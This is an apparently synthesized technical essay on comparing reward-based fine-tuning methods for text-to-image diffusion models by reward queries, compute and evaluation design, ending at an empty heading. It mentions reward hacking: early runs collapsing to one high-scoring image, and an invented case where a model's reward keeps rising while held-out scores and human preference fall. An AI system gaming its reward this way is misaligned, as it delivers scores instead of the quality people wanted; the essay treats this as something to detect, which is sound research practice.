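The argument against matching reward queries is that HPS v2 takes little compute to run. Scoring an image takes one pass through a CLIP model, while generating it in the PRDP setting takes 50 denoising steps, and training adds further passes to update the weights. Zhang and colleagues say that generating samples is a major part of the compute used in GRPO training, which often takes thousands of GPU-hours. Saving HPS v2 queries is useful mainly because it usually means generating fewer images. If a method saves queries but runs the generator more often, it reduces a step that takes little compute by adding to one that takes much more.

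Tan and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their method. It repeats the full generation process many times, and they intend it for rewards that take substantial resources to evaluate. Uehara and colleagues make the same distinction in their tutorial on reinforcement learning for diffusion models. They prioritize computation and memory when an accurate reward is already available, but consider feedback efficiency important when the reward is unknown and must be learned from new feedback.

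Matching only the number of queries ignores the cost of generating images, which is substantial even with a paid judge. Tan and colleagues' image runs took 69 to 91 minutes to generate 1,600 images on one A100 GPU, or about three seconds per image, excluding scoring. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, generation costs about $0.0017 per image, compared with $0.0026 for the Gemini query.

Scoring takes a larger share of the total computation when the generator produces an image in two steps, or when the 7-billion-parameter HPS v3 replaces HPS v2. But most training on HPS v2 is limited by computation rather than by the number of queries, so a comparison at an equal number of queries is fair only if the methods also use similar amounts of computation.

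## What published comparisons show when they are put on a reward-query axis

Papers on post-training often report how many times faster a new method is than an old one. They may measure this in reward queries, training steps or hours, and the speedup can be large in one unit and small in another. Most of the papers below give enough settings to convert steps into queries, although some conversions depend on how a paper defines a step.

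### Early results in reward queries

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, the policy-gradient method that PRDP was later compared with. One version of DDPO makes a single update from each batch of scored images. Another gets several updates from the same reward queries by reusing the batch and correcting for how much the model has changed since it generated the images.

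Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, compared DDPO with their own method, DRaFT, which backpropagates through the reward. The task was to raise the Aesthetic Score on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. (Clark and colleagues got this result from DDPO's developers, because the originally published ones came from a faulty implementation.)

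Clark and colleagues describe DRaFT as more than 200 times faster than DDPO. If that ratio refers to queries, DRaFT matched DDPO's 50,000 queries with fewer than 50,000 / 200 = 250. Each DRaFT query also returned a gradient, which DDPO's did not. Scores late in training mean little, because Clark and colleagues found that the images improved at first but the methods eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

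DRaFT-LV shows how a faster method can use more reward queries. "Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" reports that it is about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 and needs about 10% more computation. DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only the last denoising step and makes one query per generated image. DRaFT-LV with two noise samples makes three, because it also scores the finished image. If "twice as efficient" means half as many generated images, DRaFT-LV needs 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as many queries as DRaFT-1. This is rarely a problem, because a reward that returns gradients usually runs on the researcher's own hardware, where a query takes little computation.

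### Equal queries with different update rules

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with several older methods by giving each one the same number of images per group and changing only the update rule. At any given step, all the methods had therefore used the same number of queries. They used the 24 scores in a group differently:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains on the best image and discards the other 23.
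- A version of DPO for flow models trains on the best and the worst.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on all 24 and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.
- Flow-GRPO also uses all 24, but makes the below-average ones less likely.

Flow-GRPO came out well ahead on both GenEval and PickScore. An online version of DPO came second on PickScore. Every 40 steps, it replaced the model that generated its training images. Reward-weighted regression did not improve over time, even though it used every image. This may be because its weights are never negative, so it never pushes the model away from a bad image.

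This comparison is fairer than most because a method can't lead simply by scoring more images, but the results still depend on tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned DPO's main parameter, they found that training could collapse if its value was too small.

Generating training images in 10 denoising steps instead of 40 made Flow-GRPO more than four times faster, with no loss in the final reward. The speed-up is about as large as the cut in denoising steps, which suggests that the number of reward queries hardly changed. Going down to five steps did not reliably help and sometimes slowed training.

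### DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO learns from the denoising path that led to each image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, need only the finished image and its reward. Their method converts the reward into a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the average for the group. It then mixes fresh noise into the image, as in ordinary training, and adjusts the model's velocity v to reduce

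r × ‖v⁺ − (noise − picture)‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − (noise − picture)‖²

where

v⁺ = (1 − b) × old velocity + b × v

v⁻ = (1 + b) × old velocity − b × v

The setting b controls the strength of the update. An image with r near 1 pulls v towards the velocity that leads to it, while an image with r near 0 pushes v away because v has a minus sign in the second expression. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, the reward collapsed almost immediately.

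Their headline result is a GenEval score of 98% within 1,000 iterations, compared with 95% for Flow-GRPO after more than 5,000. Each iteration scores 24 images for each of 48 prompts:

queries per iteration = 48 × 24 = 1,152

DiffusionNFT = 1,000 × 1,152 = 1,152,000 queries

Flow-GRPO = more than 5,000 × 1,152 = 5,760,000 queries

The total for Flow-GRPO is less certain. Liu and colleagues give the group size of 24 but not the number of prompts per step, so the figure of 48 comes from Zheng and colleagues, who say they adopted it from Flow-GRPO. The calculation also assumes that every step uses a new batch of scored images. If Flow-GRPO made two updates per batch and counted each as a step, its total would be about 2.9 million.

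The two runs also started from different GenEval scores. Both trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but DiffusionNFT started without guidance, at 24%, while Flow-GRPO started with guidance, at 63%. In a second comparison, Zheng and colleagues started both methods without guidance and used ten denoising steps for each. The table converts those results to reward queries, again assuming 1,152 per iteration.

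| Reward | Flow-GRPO queries | Flow-GRPO result | DiffusionNFT queries | DiffusionNFT result | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 4,608,000 | 97% | 1,152,000 | 98% | 4.0 |
| Text rendering | 1,152,000 | 96% | 172,800 | 97% | 6.7 |
| PickScore | 4,608,000 | 23.62 | 2,304,000 | 24.03 | 2.0 |

Measured in reward queries, DiffusionNFT still leads on all three rewards, by a factor of two to seven. The published range of 3 to 25 refers to training time, and the factor of 25 can't be derived from these totals. It may come from comparing how long the methods took to reach the same score partway through training.

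DiffusionNFT used fewer reward queries than Flow-GRPO with little loss of image quality. After GenEval training, DiffusionNFT averaged 25.1 on HPS v2.1 on DrawBench, compared with 24.8 for Flow-GRPO, but its ImageReward score was slightly lower, at 0.68 compared with 0.74. Both scored below the original model with guidance, which had 27.9 on HPS v2.1 and 0.85 on ImageReward.

Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, including GenEval, text rendering and PickScore, in about 1,700 iterations. It nearly matched or exceeded three separate Flow-GRPO models on the reward each was trained on. Those three models took at least 11,000 iterations in total. By the same arithmetic, the single model used about 2 million scored images and the three models used about 12.7 million.

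The single model used about a sixth as many images, but it needed 40 denoising steps for each one, compared with Flow-GRPO's ten. In total, it took about 78 million denoising steps and Flow-GRPO took about 127 million, a ratio of only 1.6. Guidance would widen the gap again, because it runs the network twice at each step.

### RAM against Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, introduced RAM, which also adds fresh noise to finished images. It trains the model's velocity towards

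original model's velocity + r × [(noise − picture) − current velocity]

Here r is the reward after subtracting the group's average and rescaling, so it can be negative. Training moves the velocity towards images with positive r and away from those with negative r, while the first term keeps the model close to the original.

RAM adds noise to each image eight separate times, so one reward query produces eight training examples. Flow-GRPO also gets several examples from each image, but they all lie on one denoising path and largely repeat each other. Bergmeister and colleagues think this explains much of RAM's lead over Flow-GRPO. It can't explain RAM's lead over DiffusionNFT or AWM (which weights the ordinary flow-matching error by each image's advantage), because both also reuse images with different noise.

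All four methods trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Bergmeister and colleagues retrained DiffusionNFT and AWM with 48 prompts per step and took Flow-GRPO's results from its own paper. They state that every method used the same number of images per step. In the table, the number of queries is the number of steps times 1,152, and the number of H100 GPU-hours is the number of steps times the measured GPU time per step.

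| Reward | Method | Steps | Reward queries | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | over 5,000 | over 5,760,000 | over 3,500 | 95% |
| GenEval | AWM | 300 | 345,600 | 196 | 83% |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 900 | 1,036,800 | 509 | 95% |
| GenEval | RAM | 270 | 311,040 | 180 | 97% |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 1,200 | 1,382,400 | 598 | 92% |
| Text rendering | AWM | 200 | 230,400 | 74 | 97% |
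| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 100 | 115,200 | 30 | 96% |
| Text rendering | RAM | 60 | 69,120 | 26 | 97% |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | over 3,000 | over 3,456,000 | over 1,290 | 23.31 |
| PickScore | AWM | 1,000 | 1,152,000 | 329 | 23.39 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 1,400 | 1,612,800 | 356 | 23.29 |
| PickScore | RAM | 300 | 345,600 | 120 | 23.67 |

RAM needed the fewest queries for all three rewards and had the highest or joint-highest result. It reached Flow-GRPO's final GenEval score of 95% in about one-fiftieth as many steps, or roughly 100 steps and 115,200 queries. If Flow-GRPO made two updates per batch, it would still have used about 25 times as many queries as RAM. At a GenEval score of 90%, the published ratio is 75, but the ratio alone doesn't give either method's total.

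RAM generates each training image in 20 denoising steps, twice as many as Flow-GRPO. With 50 times fewer queries, it therefore uses 25 times fewer denoising steps during generation. It uses about 50 times fewer GPU-hours, which also include scoring and updating the weights, because a training step takes nearly the same time with both methods.

The choice between counting reward queries and counting GPU time matters more when the methods are closer. On PickScore, DiffusionNFT used 40% more queries than AWM but only 8% more GPU time, because each of its steps is faster. On text rendering, it used 67% more queries than RAM but only 19% more GPU time. The query count would matter more with a paid judge, while GPU time matters more with PickScore and an automatic text reader.

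#### What the equal settings leave unequal

AWM's poor GenEval result is weak evidence against the method. Bergmeister and colleagues acknowledge that AWM's own paper used 72 prompts per step and reported better results. They reduced this to 48 so that every method would score the same number of images at each step, but a fair comparison only requires the same total number of reward queries, divided among steps in whatever way suits each method. With groups of 24 images, 200 steps of 72 prompts would have used the same 345,600 queries as 300 steps of 48.

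RAM also benefited from more tuning than the retrained methods. Bergmeister and colleagues chose its reward coefficient separately for each task, aiming for a high training reward and good image-quality scores. For the retrained methods, they kept the published settings apart from the number of prompts. The table excludes the queries used in RAM's trial runs, and each additional full-length GenEval run would have added 311,040. RAM's image-quality scores are also not fully held out, because they were used in choosing its settings.

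Guidance also differed between methods at the final evaluation. Bergmeister and colleagues used it for RAM but not for AWM or DiffusionNFT, because it lowered those two methods' GenEval scores. After GenEval training, the average ImageReward on DrawBench was 1.19 for RAM, 1.03 for Flow-GRPO, 0.67 for AWM and 0.30 for DiffusionNFT. Zheng and colleagues found that guidance alone raised the original model's ImageReward from −0.58 to 0.85, so it could account for part of RAM's lead. Zheng and colleagues' own DiffusionNFT model scored 0.68 without guidance, compared with 0.30 for the retrained version.

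The text-rendering results show most clearly why query counts need to be reported with a measure of image quality. ImageReward rose from 0.82 for the original model to 0.95 with Flow-GRPO, but fell to 0.44 with RAM, −0.85 with AWM and −0.97 with DiffusionNFT. Flow-GRPO used 20 times as many queries as RAM and rendered text less accurately, but its other images were better. Bergmeister and colleagues say that stopping RAM earlier gives better images but less accurate text. A researcher who cares about both would need to compare the methods at the same image quality, which the final results alone don't allow.

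### Choosing which prompts to spend queries on

The methods above differ in how they use scored images. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) instead keeps the training method the same and changes which prompts receive reward queries.

Some prompts give a group-based method almost no training signal. Suppose a model gets "a photo of a bench" right 99% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward and independent images, all 24 images in a group would pass with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, in which case the group's 24 queries would be wasted.

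SPROUT tries to avoid such prompts before generating any images. After each iteration, it records how strongly each prompt's images changed the model, measured by the size of the gradient. A small model then learns to predict the gradient size from the prompt's text and does so for every prompt in the pool, including those the generator has never tried. SPROUT goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with a probability that rises with its predicted gradient size. Every prompt keeps at least a small chance of selection, so the training set doesn't shrink to a narrow group.

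Hu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GenEval as the reward. The training method was DGPO, which compares images within a group, as GRPO does. Every prompt-selection method chose eight prompts per iteration and generated the same number of images, G, for each. SPROUT matched the final score of uniform random selection in about 44% of the iterations. If uniform selection took T iterations, the comparison is

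uniform selection = T × 8 × G queries

SPROUT = 0.44 × T × 8 × G queries

T and G cancel, so SPROUT used about 2.27 times fewer queries. It also chooses its prompts without generating images. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier method, AdaGRPO, generates a test image for every candidate prompt, and a fair count would have to include those images.

The gain also appeared on prompts outside GenEval. SPROUT reached uniform selection's best score with 2.30 times fewer iterations on DPG-Bench and 2.65 times fewer on T2I-CompBench++. Hu and colleagues averaged the curves behind these figures over three runs, and the advantage held under four reward models they had not used in training. Generating and scoring images took about 56% of each iteration. Because SPROUT needs fewer whole iterations, it should also save most of the time spent on updates.

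The factor of 2.27 may not carry over to a stronger model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores only 43% on GenEval before training, so its easy and hard prompts differ from a recent model's. Prompt selection could matter more for a strong model that already passes most prompts, but testing that would require another experiment.

### Queries spent on a single request

Methods that steer a frozen generator raise a different problem for counting queries, because they usually use their queries on one prompt. Tan and colleagues set the budget in advance for Flow-Direct, which stores every scored image. L rounds of N images use L × N queries.

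The first round is ordinary generation. In later rounds, the program compares the half-noisy image x with all the stored images and calculates two weighted averages. In the notation of flow matching, the weights for a stored image are

first average: exp(−‖x − (1 − t) × stored image‖² / 2t² + reward)

second average: exp(−‖x − (1 − t) × stored image‖² / 2t²)

Both averages give more weight to stored images that could plausibly have produced x, but the first also gives more weight to those with high rewards. The difference between the averages gives the steering direction. In theory, each round multiplies the probability of an image by exp(reward), so ten rounds multiply it by exp(10 × reward), which gives the same distribution as a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

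The theory requires an unlimited supply of stored images, and budgets of 200, 400 or 800 queries give only a rough estimate. Tan and colleagues report better results than existing steering methods. Best-of-N using all the queries is a useful baseline for these budgets. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 200 images is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, the best of 400 about 3.0 and the best of 800 about 3.2. Best-of-N therefore gains little from the last 600 queries, and a method that learns from its earlier scores has the most room to outperform it over that range.

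Sequential Monte Carlo, another approach to steering, generates several candidates in parallel. At certain points it scores them, copies the promising ones and drops the others. The table compares two possible baselines with a hypothetical run that takes four candidates through 40 denoising steps and scores them five times.

| Method | Reward queries | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo, four candidates scored five times | 20 | 160 |
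| Best of four independent images | 4 | 160 |
| Best of 20 independent images | 20 | 800 |

Sequential Monte Carlo and the best of four images use the same amount of computation for generation, but sequential Monte Carlo uses five times as many reward queries. The best of 20 images uses the same number of queries as sequential Monte Carlo, but takes five times as many denoising steps. Both baselines are valid, but a paper that reports only one leaves out half of the trade-off. The queries also aren't equally informative. Clark and colleagues point out that a prediction of the finished image made early in generation is blurry and unlike the images that most scorers were trained on.

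Optimising the initial noise similarly requires repeated reward queries and image generations. DOODL, which Clark and colleagues include among their baselines, backpropagates through the whole generation process to find noise that produces a higher-scoring image. If it generated and scored one image per round, 50 rounds would take 50 queries and 50 complete generations. It also has to start again for every prompt, whereas a trained model can apply what it has learned to new prompts.

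### What "faster" usually measures

The table compares the main claims about training efficiency on a single axis, the number of reward queries. A ratio above 1 means the new method used fewer queries.

| Comparison | Published ratio | Unit | Ratio in reward queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT and DDPO | over 200 | speed | over 200, if speed means queries |
| DRaFT-LV and DRaFT-1 | about 2 | training efficiency | about 0.7 |
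| Flow-GRPO with 10 and with 40 denoising steps | over 4 | training time | about 1 |
| DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO | 3 to 25 | training time | 2 to 7 |
| RAM and Flow-GRPO | 34 to 50 | training steps | 34 to 50, or half that |
| SPROUT and uniform selection | 2.27 | iterations | 2.27 |

Ratios of training steps convert well to ratios of reward queries when both methods score the same number of images per step, as with SPROUT and probably with RAM. Ratios of training time convert poorly, because a method can save time by using fewer denoising steps or by leaving out guidance. Two of the leads disappear when methods are compared by queries. Flow-GRPO needs about as many queries with 10 denoising steps as with 40, and DRaFT-LV appears to need more than DRaFT-1, though that depends on how Clark and colleagues measured efficiency. The other rankings stay the same, though a method described as "25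 times faster" may need only a few times fewer queries.

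## How to design a comparison at an equal reward-query budget

An equal-budget comparison tests which of two methods produces the better generator when both start from the same model and score the same number of images. Guidance, tuning and chance can also make one method look better, and readers can rarely separate these effects afterwards. They are much easier to account for before the first run.

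*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared one image from the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with best-of-16 from the original model on 398 new prompts. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote down the guidance scale, the number of samples, the model that would pick the best image and a single main test. Without such a plan, a researcher can run many tests and report only the one that came out well.

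### Fix everything except the method

Both methods should start from the same saved model and train on the same prompts, because a training set with many position prompts improves position scores under any method. They also need the same resolution, sampler, and reward version and scale. Scales are easy to mix up because papers don't all use the same one. For example, *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cosine similarity by 10/3 to get CLIPScore, instead of the usual 2.5.

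The number of denoising steps can affect a ranking too. Zou and colleagues compared ways of adding randomness during GRPO training and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. In their 10-step runs, a sampler called CPS finished with a higher Aesthetic Score than Flow-GRPO's sampler (6.67 versus 6.53). In their 30-step runs, which had a third as many training iterations, CPS finished lower (6.69 versus 6.74).

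Guidance raises HPS without any training, so the comparison needs a rule for setting its scale. Using the same scale for every method is simplest, but it can handicap some of them, since guidance helps RAM and lowers the rewards of DiffusionNFT and AWM. It is fairer to choose each method's scale from the same short list, using development prompts (prompts excluded from both training and the final test), and to report results at a common scale as well. Bhatnagar tuned the baseline this way, trying four scales for the original model and choosing 7 instead of the usual 4.5.

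### Give each method the same tuning allowance

The plan should state the budget and what counts against it. For example, each method might get 100,000 reward queries for its final run and another 100,000 for trial runs, including any queries used to choose a checkpoint. Without a limit on trial runs, the method whose developers tried more settings has an advantage that doesn't show in the final run's query count. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) cites a study of generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, in which equal tuning budgets erased most of the reported gains.

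Using the same settings for every method doesn't tune them equally, because a learning rate that suits one may be too high for another. In *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Hao and colleagues gave all their baselines the same settings, so part of the gap between methods may come from how well those settings suited each one.

If a team can tune only once, it should tune the baseline. Hu and colleagues chose their learning rate using uniform prompt selection, the baseline they compared with SPROUT, and didn't use the test set to choose it. Any advantage from tuning therefore went to the baseline, which makes SPROUT's lead more convincing.

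### Report whole curves, with compute beside queries

A result at one budget can't show whether a method learns quickly and then stalls. Hu and colleagues compared SPROUT with a version that selects prompts by how much their rewards vary. Each run scored 19,200 images (100 × 8 × 24). SPROUT had the higher average GenEval score during training, but the other version had the higher final score, 49.3% to 48.3%. Reporting only one of these measures would have made one method look better, but neither gap was larger than its error, so the two may be equally good.

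Three or more budgets, each several times the last, cover the range better than evenly spaced ones because gains usually slow as queries increase. Checkpoints saved during a long run can provide the results for the smaller budgets, but they may understate what a method could do, since its developers might choose a higher learning rate for a short run.

Wu and colleagues rejected matching by queries as unfair to faster methods and instead gave each method two hours on four A100 GPUs. Their argument is good for a reward that takes as little computation as HPS v2.1, but methods given equal time can use very different numbers of queries. Zou and colleagues' two settings both took about three days, but one ran for 3,000 iterations and the other for 1,000. If each iteration scored the same number of images, the first used three times as many queries.

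It therefore makes sense to report queries, denoising steps and GPU-hours together. A design can sometimes match methods on more than one of these. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) matches its own method and Flow-GRPO on both network and reward evaluations per epoch.

### Choose checkpoints and baselines fairly

Suppose a run saves 25 equally good checkpoints, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 25 scores will be about two points too high on average. Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can therefore make a method appear to improve when it has not. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint by its score on the development prompts or by always using the last one.

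Every comparison also needs the original model, to show whether training helped, and best-of-N, to show whether training helped more than selection would have. N should also be chosen on development prompts. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with language models on mathematics problems in which the selected answer's score kept rising with N while its accuracy peaked and then fell. One of its rules for choosing N estimates a cautious lower bound on the improvement at each N and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the rule uses a single sample.

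In Bhatnagar's main test, a single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts with the original model and 68.0% with the trained model. Best-of-16 sampling from the original model reached 58.8%, which closed most of the gap, but it took 28.7 seconds per prompt instead of 1.75. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save as much GPU time as it used after about 134,000 prompts. Comparing the trained model only with single images from the original would not have shown this tradeoff between training and best-of-16.

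The average gap also combined very different results for different types of prompt. Human judges put the trained model 37 points ahead on prompts that asked for a position. On the rest, they put best-of-16 two points ahead, which is well within the error. A comparison should therefore report results by prompt type as well as overall.

### Use judges that differ from the reward and the picker

Bhatnagar's results also show how much the comparison depends on the judge. Best-of-16 scored 10.8 points below the trained model when an object detector with GenEval's rules judged the images, 0.5 points above it when a vision-language model judged the same 796 images, and 5.5 points below it when people did.

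A held-out evaluator should differ from both the reward used in training and the picker. The detector, which resembled the reward, accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images. The vision-language model, which resembled the picker, accepted 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images.

In the human test, the judges shouldn't know which model made an image, and the order should be random. Bhatnagar gave both images for a prompt to the same person, so that a strict judge was equally strict with both models. The wording of the question needs to be fixed in advance, because how people are asked can change the ranking. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people rated four generators in several ways. On one set of prompts, Google's Imagen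 came last on a general five-point rating, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last when people answered separate yes-or-no questions about each detail.

The test must also be large enough. Bhatnagar's original plan included a human comparison on only 80 prompts, which gave a gap of 1.3 points with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 points ahead. The comparison therefore could not rule out either a serious loss or a clear win.

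### Compare at equal reward and at equal distance

A method that changes the model faster will often reach a higher reward and damage the model more after the same number of queries. Two further comparisons help to separate speed from quality.

To compare methods at equal reward, the researcher finds the point on each method's curve where it reaches a chosen HPS v2.1 score, such as 31, and compares the GenEval scores and human ratings at those points. This shows which method lost more prompt compliance in reaching the same reward.

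At equal distance, the researcher compares points where the tuned models are equally far from the original by KL divergence. With a random sampler, this can be calculated along the denoising steps, provided both methods use the same sampler and number of steps. Best-of-N has a simple formula when no two images have the same score:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is about 1.8. A method with a higher reward at the same KL distance has gained more reward from the same amount of change. But KL doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, so this comparison still needs to be paired with the human test.

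### How large the measurement error is

A GenEval score of 70% normally comes from 553 × 4 = 2,212 images. If all of them were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,212) = 1.9 percentage points

*ORCA* (2026) estimates its GenEval errors on this basis, by resampling the 2,212 single results. But four images for one prompt are not four independent tests. A model that can't draw a toothbrush above a bus will probably fail all four times. If the images for each prompt always passed or failed together, there would be only 553 separate results:

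1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 553) = 3.8 percentage points

*Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) uses 553 as its sample size. The truth usually lies between the two, and the correlation ρ between images for the same prompt decides where:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + 3ρ) / 2,212)

With ρ = 0.5, the margin is 3.0 points. For two models with independent errors, the margin on the difference is √2 times as large, or between 2.7 and 5.4 points. One run of each model is therefore not enough to confirm many of the reported gains of two or three points. Margins are wider for single tasks, and a 70% score on the 100 position prompts has a margin of 4.5 to 9 points.

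Repeating the test with new noise doesn't measure the part of this error that comes from the choice of prompts. If every prompt always passed or always failed, each repetition would give the same score, but a different set of 553 prompts could still give a different score. *Images Talk Back* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.33 points across seeds on GenEval, which doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, calls the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty and warns against comparing models by seed variation alone.

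For HPS v2, the benchmark's ten groups of 80 prompts make the calculation easy. If the group averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their mean is

0.15 / √10 = 0.047

With ten groups, the 95% margin is 2.26 times the standard error, or about 0.11. A lead of 0.02 is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, while 0.5 is far outside the margin. The v2.1 scores cover a wider range, so they need their own calculation.

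### Compare the models prompt by prompt

Both models find some prompts hard and others easy. A paired comparison removes much of this shared variation by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt, then averaging the differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √number of prompts

A standard deviation of 0.15 between group scores on HPS v2 implies a standard deviation of about 1.34 between scores on individual prompts. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across 800 prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt reduces the standard error of the difference in their mean scores from 0.067 to 0.030.

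Pairing the results by prompt can change the conclusion, as it does in Bhatnagar's human test. Best-of-16 was correct for 70.4% of the 398 prompts and the trained model for 75.9%. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as separate samples, the 5.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.1 points, so it could be chance. But the two images got different verdicts on only 96 prompts, with 59 favouring the trained model and 37 favouring best-of-16. A paired analysis based on those prompts reduces the margin to about 4.8 points, so the interval excludes zero.

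A paired bootstrap is a convenient way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' GenEval scores. It redraws the prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. It should redraw prompts within each of the six tasks and keep all images for a prompt together. Giving both models the same starting noise can reduce the error further.

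Wiles and colleagues used another paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. On one of their prompt sets, Stable Diffusion XL had the best average under all three absolute rating methods, but it was about equal to Muse, a Google model, in the tests.

### Train each method several times

All these margins describe particular trained models. A comparison of methods also has to account for variation between training runs, which differ in prompt order and random noise. Testing more images from the same models does not measure this variation.

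Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of an image generator with different random seeds. Retraining changed the FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained copy. For their largest model, the best seed needed half as much training as the worst to reach the same FID. They trained models from scratch on ImageNet, so the exact ratios may not apply to post-training. Still, a single run of each method is weak support for a claim that one needs 1.3 times fewer queries.

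Hu and colleagues' results give a direct estimate of how much GenEval scores vary between post-training runs. Uniform prompt selection scored 47.0% over three runs, with a 95% margin of 5.1 points. With three runs, the margin is 4.30 times the standard deviation divided by √3, so the standard deviation between runs was about two points. Five runs with the same standard deviation would halve the margin, mainly because three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

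Hu and colleagues also paired the runs, using the same three seeds for each method. SPROUT's final lead of 1.3 points was well within the error, but its lead averaged over training was 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.3. The 2.27-fold reduction in iterations was less stable, ranging from 1.17-fold to 2.55-fold in individual runs.

Error bars can give false confidence if they leave out variation between training runs. Zou and colleagues report PickScores of 23.745 for PRECISE and 23.670 for CPS, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.002. These deviations come from three evaluations of one trained model per method, and the researchers acknowledge that they trained each configuration only once. The gap is many times larger than either deviation, but retraining could vary the scores by more than repeated evaluation does. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives a useful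 rule: resample whatever varies in the question. Generalising to new prompts requires resampling prompts, and generalising to new training runs requires several runs.

### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two methods, A and B, train the same generator on HPS v2.1. Each has the same tuning allowance and five training runs, with checkpoints at 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000 queries. The table gives the averages.

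| Model | Reward queries | GPU-hours per run | KL from original | HPS v2.1 | GenEval (%) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 63 | 0.90 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 per image | 0 | 1.8 | 29.6 | 65 | 1.00 |
| A | 20,000 | 10 | 3 | 29.4 | 65 | 1.02 |
| A | 80,000 | 40 | 12 | 31.0 | 64 | 1.12 |
| A | 320,000 | 160 | 30 | 31.8 | 58 | 1.18 |
| B | 20,000 | 25 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 64 | 0.97 |
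| B | 80,000 | 100 | 6 | 30.6 | 67 | 1.11 |
| B | 320,000 | 400 | 12 | 32.6 | 66 | 1.19 |

The paired 95% margins for differences between A and B are 0.3 on HPS v2.1, 2.5 points on GenEval and 0.04 on ImageReward, the held-out preference score. At each budget, people also compared the two methods' images blind on 400 prompts, with 80 pairs from each training run. They chose A's image 57% of the time at 20,000 queries, B's 53% of the time at 80,000 and B's 62% of the time at 320,000. Each percentage has a margin of about five points.

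The HPS curves cross between 80,000 and 320,000 queries, so a paper could report these results in very different ways. The next table uses linear interpolation on a logarithmic axis to estimate comparisons that fall between two checkpoints.

| Reading | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 at 20,000 queries | 29.4 and 28.3 | A is better |
| HPS v2.1 at 320,000 queries | 31.8 and 32.6 | B is better |
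| Queries to reach 29.4 | 20,000 and about 39,000 | A is almost twice as efficient |
| Queries to reach 31.8 | 320,000 and about 184,000 | B is 1.7 times as efficient |
| HPS v2.1 at 100 GPU-hours | about 31.5 and 30.6 | A is better |
| HPS v2.1 at a KL of 12 | 31.0 and 32.6 | B is better |
| ImageReward at 320,000 queries | 1.18 and 1.19 | Both improved, with no clear winner |
| GenEval at 320,000 queries | 58% and 66% | B is better, and A is worse than no training |

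*In the results, A's figure comes first.*

Someone with 20,000 queries should use A, because it clearly leads in HPS, people prefer its images and its GenEval score is no worse. But best-of-16 does about as well on the automatic scores and uses fewer queries for anyone who needs fewer than 1,250 images.

At 80,000 queries, the choice between A and B depends on the purpose. A scores slightly higher on HPS, B scores three points higher on GenEval, and people have no clear preference. B looks better at equal reward, because when it reaches A's HPS of 31.0, after about 106,000 queries, its GenEval score is still about 67%, compared with A's 64%.

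At 320,000 queries, B is the better choice. A's HPS and ImageReward scores have both risen, but its GenEval score has fallen by six points since the previous checkpoint. To check this, the researchers ask people to compare A's final images with the untouched model's on another 400 prompts, and people choose A's only 44% of the time. A is now reward hacking, since its HPS is still rising despite these results. ImageReward has risen too, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

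### Objections

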